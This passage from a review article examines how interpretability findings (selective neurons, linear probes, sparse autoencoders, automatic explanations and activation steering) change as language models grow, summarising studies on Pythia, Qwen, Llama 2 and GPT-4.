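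The average over the whole network could also fall while the matched neurons became more selective. Suppose matched neurons went from 10 per cent of the network with an average selectivity score of 5 to 3 per cent with an average of 10, and all others scored zero. The network's average would fall from 0.5 to 0.3.

### A neuron for JavaScript

The matched neurons in larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models respond more often to specialised text, especially code and mathematics. A random sample of other neurons showed no such shift.

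Dravid and colleagues tested how specialised one neuron can be. They took a matched neuron from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that seemed to respond to JavaScript, and ranked functions from a collection of code in six programming languages by the neuron's average activation. They kept the highest-ranked functions until the number of tokens equalled the number of JavaScript tokens in the collection. They repeated this with an unmatched neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript, for comparison.

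The score is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the selected code that is JavaScript and the share of the JavaScript that was selected.

| Selection method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 |
| Unmatched neuron | 0.09 |
| Word statistics learned from JavaScript examples | 0.83 |
| Asking the same Pythia model to name the language | 0.98 |
| Matched neuron | 0.98 |

The researchers then trained a GPT-2 model further on each selection. Its perplexity on new JavaScript fell from 6.73 to 3.02 with the matched neuron's selection and to 3.01 with the correct one.

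This is an impressive result for a single unlabelled neuron, but it compares one neuron of each kind in one model, so it can't show an effect of size. It also covers only what a person can read from the neuron, which could detect JavaScript perfectly without affecting how Pythia writes it.

In a separate test on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the researchers set 2,672 matched neurons to zero, about 7 per cent of the total. This damaged the model's predictions much more than zeroing the same number of unmatched neurons in the same layers. The model therefore relies heavily on its matched neurons, at least at this size. If bigger models also rely heavily on theirs, the shrinking share of matched neurons matters less.

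### Why the share would shrink

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a model of how a network might divide limited capacity among its features. They rank the features of language by how much they help prediction, with r = 1 for the most useful, and assume that a feature's importance falls as r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score s, which is the ratio of the variation in its best neuron that comes from that feature to the variation that comes from everything else. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of the variation.

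The network then maximises

Σ r^(−β) × ln(1 + s)

while the sum of all the isolation scores stays below a budget proportional to N, the number of neurons. The logarithm means that cleaning up a messy feature helps more than cleaning up an already clean one by the same amount.

At the best allocation, one more unit of isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any. That value is r^(−β) ÷ (1 + s), and setting it equal across features gives

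s = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

where r₀ is the rank at which isolation runs out. Features beyond r₀ have no neuron of their own and stay mixed together in superposition. Adding up the isolation scores shows that, in large networks, the budget grows as r₀^β. So r₀ grows as N^(1/β), and so does the number of features above any fixed isolation score.

With β = 2, the budget works out at (r₀ − 1)². If the budget equals the number of neurons, and a feature needs a score of at least 3 to produce a match, the results for two networks are:

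| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank where isolation runs out | 101 | 1,001 |
| Features with a score of at least 3 | 50 | 500 |
| As a share of neurons | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Score of the 10th feature | 101 | 10,019 |
| Score of the 200th feature | 0 | 24 |
| Score of the 2,000th feature | 0 | 0 |

A network a hundred times as large has ten times as many isolated features, so they make up a tenth as large a share of the network. The features that were already isolated in the smaller network also become much cleaner, which is the pattern in the vocabulary scores.

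The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β values from 2 down to about 1.4. But nobody measured β independently, and the model can reproduce any exponent below 1 with a suitable choice of β. Dravid and colleagues also ran simulations that agreed with the theory, but they had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons. The simulations therefore show that the matching method can find isolated features, but they don't show that real networks allocate room this way.

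The most important assumption is that the number of features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons. If language had only 500 features, the smaller network in the table would isolate 50 of them and the larger one could isolate them all. The readable share of features would rise from 10 to 100 per cent, while the readable share of neurons would still fall. This may be why Guide Labs, which used a fixed library of concepts, found that results improved with size, while the neuron study found that the share of readable neurons shrank.

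The trend also doesn't hold for every network. Dravid and colleagues found similar power laws in several families of image models, but not in DINOv3, whose training constrains its intermediate layers. How a network is trained may therefore matter as much as its size.

### Concepts that probes can find

A feature without its own neuron can still have a direction in the hidden state, which a probe can look for. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) used a very simple probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They took the difference between the average hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as the direction for grammaticality. They then tested it on 67 sets of sentences, each about a different grammatical contrast.

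A probe counted as successful on a set if it beat probes fitted to shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points. Probes succeeded on 9 of the 67 sets for the smallest Pythia model and on 63 for Qwen3-14B. Parameter count predicted success better than any other factor the researchers considered, but the newer families were trained on different and often much larger amounts of data, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of parameter count from that of training data.

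Pythia provides a better test because its models were all trained on the same text. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) probed these models for signals of what it calls factual self-awareness. The probes' advantage over random guessing rose steadily with model size, and it rose more on new examples than on those used to fit the probes. So the improvement with size is not due only to larger models' probes having more parameters with which to memorise examples.

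Some concepts are readable at every size. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) could predict the latitude and longitude of cities from the hidden states of all 17 models they examined, which ranged from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

None of this shows that the models use what the probes find. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two standard checks. The first gives words random labels to see how well a probe can do just by memorising words. The second removes the direction the probe found and measures how much the model's performance drops. Only the second check tests whether the model uses that direction, and it would be easy to run on the same model family at several sizes.

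Li and Kim compared their probe with the models' behaviour, measured by whether a model gave the grammatical version of a sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. In small models, comparing probabilities identified the grammatical version more often than the probe did, by up to 13.4 percentage points. In larger models the probe caught up, and in some it was ahead by up to 6.9 points. A small model can therefore act on a grammatical distinction that a simple probe fails to find. When probe accuracy improves with model size, some of the improvement may come from knowledge that smaller models already have becoming easier to detect.

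### The dictionary that a larger model needs

Probes find only the concepts that a researcher thinks to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to find all the concepts a model represents. It learns a dictionary of n features, each with its own direction, and rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of those directions. It works much like Guide Labs' concept module, but researchers train it after the language model has been trained and leave that model unchanged.

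In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained autoencoders on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture. With 32 active features per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

The numbers for GPT-4 itself show how steep this cost is. By the law that Gao and colleagues fitted, with 32 active features, the error is roughly

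error ≈ 0.20 + 1.5 × n^(−0.16)

where 1 is the error of always guessing the average hidden state. A dictionary of 131,000 features gives an error of about 0.42, and one of 16.8 million gives 0.30. Halving the second term takes about 70 times as many features, and the first term remains however large the dictionary gets.

An error of 0.30 leaves out information that is important to the model's predictions. When the researchers replaced the hidden state at one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on another common measure, but that measure compares it with deleting the hidden state altogether, which is a very low standard.

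*SAEBench* (2025) compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. Larger dictionaries generally got better automatic ratings for how interpretable their individual features are, but absorption got worse in almost every design. Absorption happens when a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a "dessert" feature might stay off for ice cream because a separate "ice cream" feature activates instead. Despite the better ratings, most designs also got worse on a test of control, which switches off a fixed number of features to remove an unwanted correlation.

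These results come from varying the dictionary while keeping the model fixed. But absorption may also be worse in larger models if they need larger dictionaries. Some recent work still focuses on the dictionary, such as *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026), which studies how dictionary width and the variety of training activations interact.

### Automatic explanations of neurons

Researchers can also ask a language model to describe what a neuron responds to and test whether the description predicts where the neuron activates. Published scores provide little evidence about the effect of size. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports median scores between 0.53 and 0.62 for neurons in two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, where guessing gives about 0.5. For comparable groups of neurons, one measure gave 0.62 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.55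 in Llama 3.1 8B. If two models of nearly the same size differ this much, researchers comparing model families could easily mistake a difference between developers for an effect of size.

The same study also found that a larger scorer model gives higher scores to identical explanations. A researcher who used a stronger scorer for newer, larger models would therefore see higher scores even if the neurons were equally hard to describe.

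High scores may not depend on the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 stored scoring runs, mostly for autoencoder features from the small GPT-2 model. In 735 runs, a simple rule that exploited the layout of the test without using the explanation beat the displayed score.

The best comparison across sizes comes from image models. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most strongly and asked whether they shared a single visual feature. For larger models, GPT-5.4 answered yes more often for matched neurons and less often for the others. Matched neurons are a minority that shrinks as models grow, so a typical neuron in a large image model is probably harder to describe than one in a small model. GPT-5.4's answers were imperfect but informative, since it correctly predicted which new images would activate a neuron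 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

In ordinary language models too, a neuron that detects a concept can't necessarily be used to control the text. When Wu and colleagues forced on the individual neurons most selective for a concept, the text got worse and the concept did not appear. Using a direction spread across many neurons made the concept appear.

### Does steering get weaker?

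Steering tests whether a direction can change what a model writes. The studies that compared sizes reached three different answers.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering had less effect in larger models. They calculated the average difference between hidden states for refusing and for complying with harmful requests, then added it to or subtracted it from the hidden states of Llama 2 chat models. The peak effect, estimated from a fitted curve, was about 0.21 in the model with 7 billion parameters, 0.09 in the one with 13 billion and 0.08 in the one with 70 billion. They suggest that the additional computation in larger models overwhelms the effect of steering.

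Almost all of the drop occurs between the first two models, and a curve with three adjustable constants can closely fit three points like these whatever the true relationship is. The study also covers only refusal, a behaviour the developers had trained into these chat models. A model that already refuses nearly everything can't refuse much more, and steering towards refusal was indeed weaker than steering away from it at all three sizes.

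In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that steering became more effective as models grew, then levelled off. Across Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, and the average increase in the target word's probability grew from 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Neither the number of steerable concepts nor their readability through the output head improved between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

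Wu and colleagues argue that such trends can come from how researchers measure steering strength. In the Qwen3 models, an unscaled steering vector ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the hidden state's length, with no clear relation to model size. Adding the vector at "strength 1" therefore shifted the hidden state, relative to its length, more than twice as far in some models as in others.

They scaled the push to the same percentage of the hidden state in every model. To steer towards Paris, for example, they measured how much the push raised the probability of Paris words relative to Tokyo words. A concept passed if its own direction raised this ratio, the rival's direction lowered it and random directions did neither. They then compared a fixed layer and strength with settings chosen on other concepts:

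| Qwen3 parameters | Concepts passing, fixed setting | Concepts passing, chosen setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50% | 71% |
| 1.7 billion | 88% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 25% | 79% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 79% |
| 14 billion | 25% | 75% |

The fixed setting makes steering appear to collapse in the larger models. With chosen settings, steering works at every size and shows no significant trend with size. It also worked in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

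The steering effect showed no significant trend with model size, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish that there is no trend. The effect changed by an estimated +0.31 on a logarithmic scale for each doubling of model size, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, this amounts to a fourfold increase in the effect on the Paris–Tokyo ratio, with an interval from a 40 per cent decrease to a 28-fold increase. The evidence rules out a complete loss of steering across these models, but not a moderate gain or a small decline.

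Ali and colleagues did not scale their vectors to the hidden state either, so the decline in Llama 2 might also disappear with scaling. Finding out would require repeating their experiment.

### Readable concepts that steering cannot reach

Billa also directly measured the gap between reading out a concept and steering with it. In one test, Billa applied the model's own output head to an earlier layer's hidden state and checked whether the correct word ranked first. In the other, Billa trained a small network to transform the hidden state before applying the output head.

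For geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, the small network recovered the right answer every time, but the output head alone did so for only 28 per cent of prompts at its best layer. At a middle layer, the small network got over 70 per cent of answers right in all five groups of questions, and the output head got none. Steering at a middle layer had little or no effect, so although the information was present, it was not in a form that simple steering could change.

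The readings of the output head were good predictors of steering across concepts, with the correlation rising from 0.42 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.86 in the largest. The same arithmetic that makes Guide Labs' breakdown exact explains this. Near the end of the network, an added vector contributes to each logit roughly separately from everything else, so steering works if the vector points towards the right words.

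Part of the gain with size may arise because larger models answer more questions correctly. The output head can rarely read out the correct answer to a question that the model gets wrong, so a more accurate model will also appear more readable. Scoring only the questions that all sizes answer correctly would remove this effect.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that, in several model families, steering works more reliably for concepts whose positive and negative examples lie further apart in the hidden states. This connects readability to steering, though one doesn't guarantee the other. Successful steering shows that a direction can influence the text, but not that the model normally relies on it.

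### Number, quality or share

The number of readable features grows with model size in most of these comparisons, and the matched neurons also improve in quality. Larger models have readable features for a larger share of a fixed list of grammatical contrasts or factual concepts, but readable neurons make up a smaller share of all their neurons. Autoencoders also need larger dictionaries to describe the same fraction of the hidden state as models grow.

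The second kind of share matters more to someone who wants to know everything a model is doing. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. In the Pythia comparison, the number of matched neurons, which are the promising ones to study, rose tenfold from 517 to 5,178, but the number of unmatched neurons left to explain rose 36-fold from 2,555 to 93,126.

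Counting neurons may still exaggerate the gap, because matched neurons contribute more to the model's output than unmatched ones. Repeating the deletion test on Pythia models of several sizes would show whether this difference grows fast enough to make up for the matched neurons' shrinking share.
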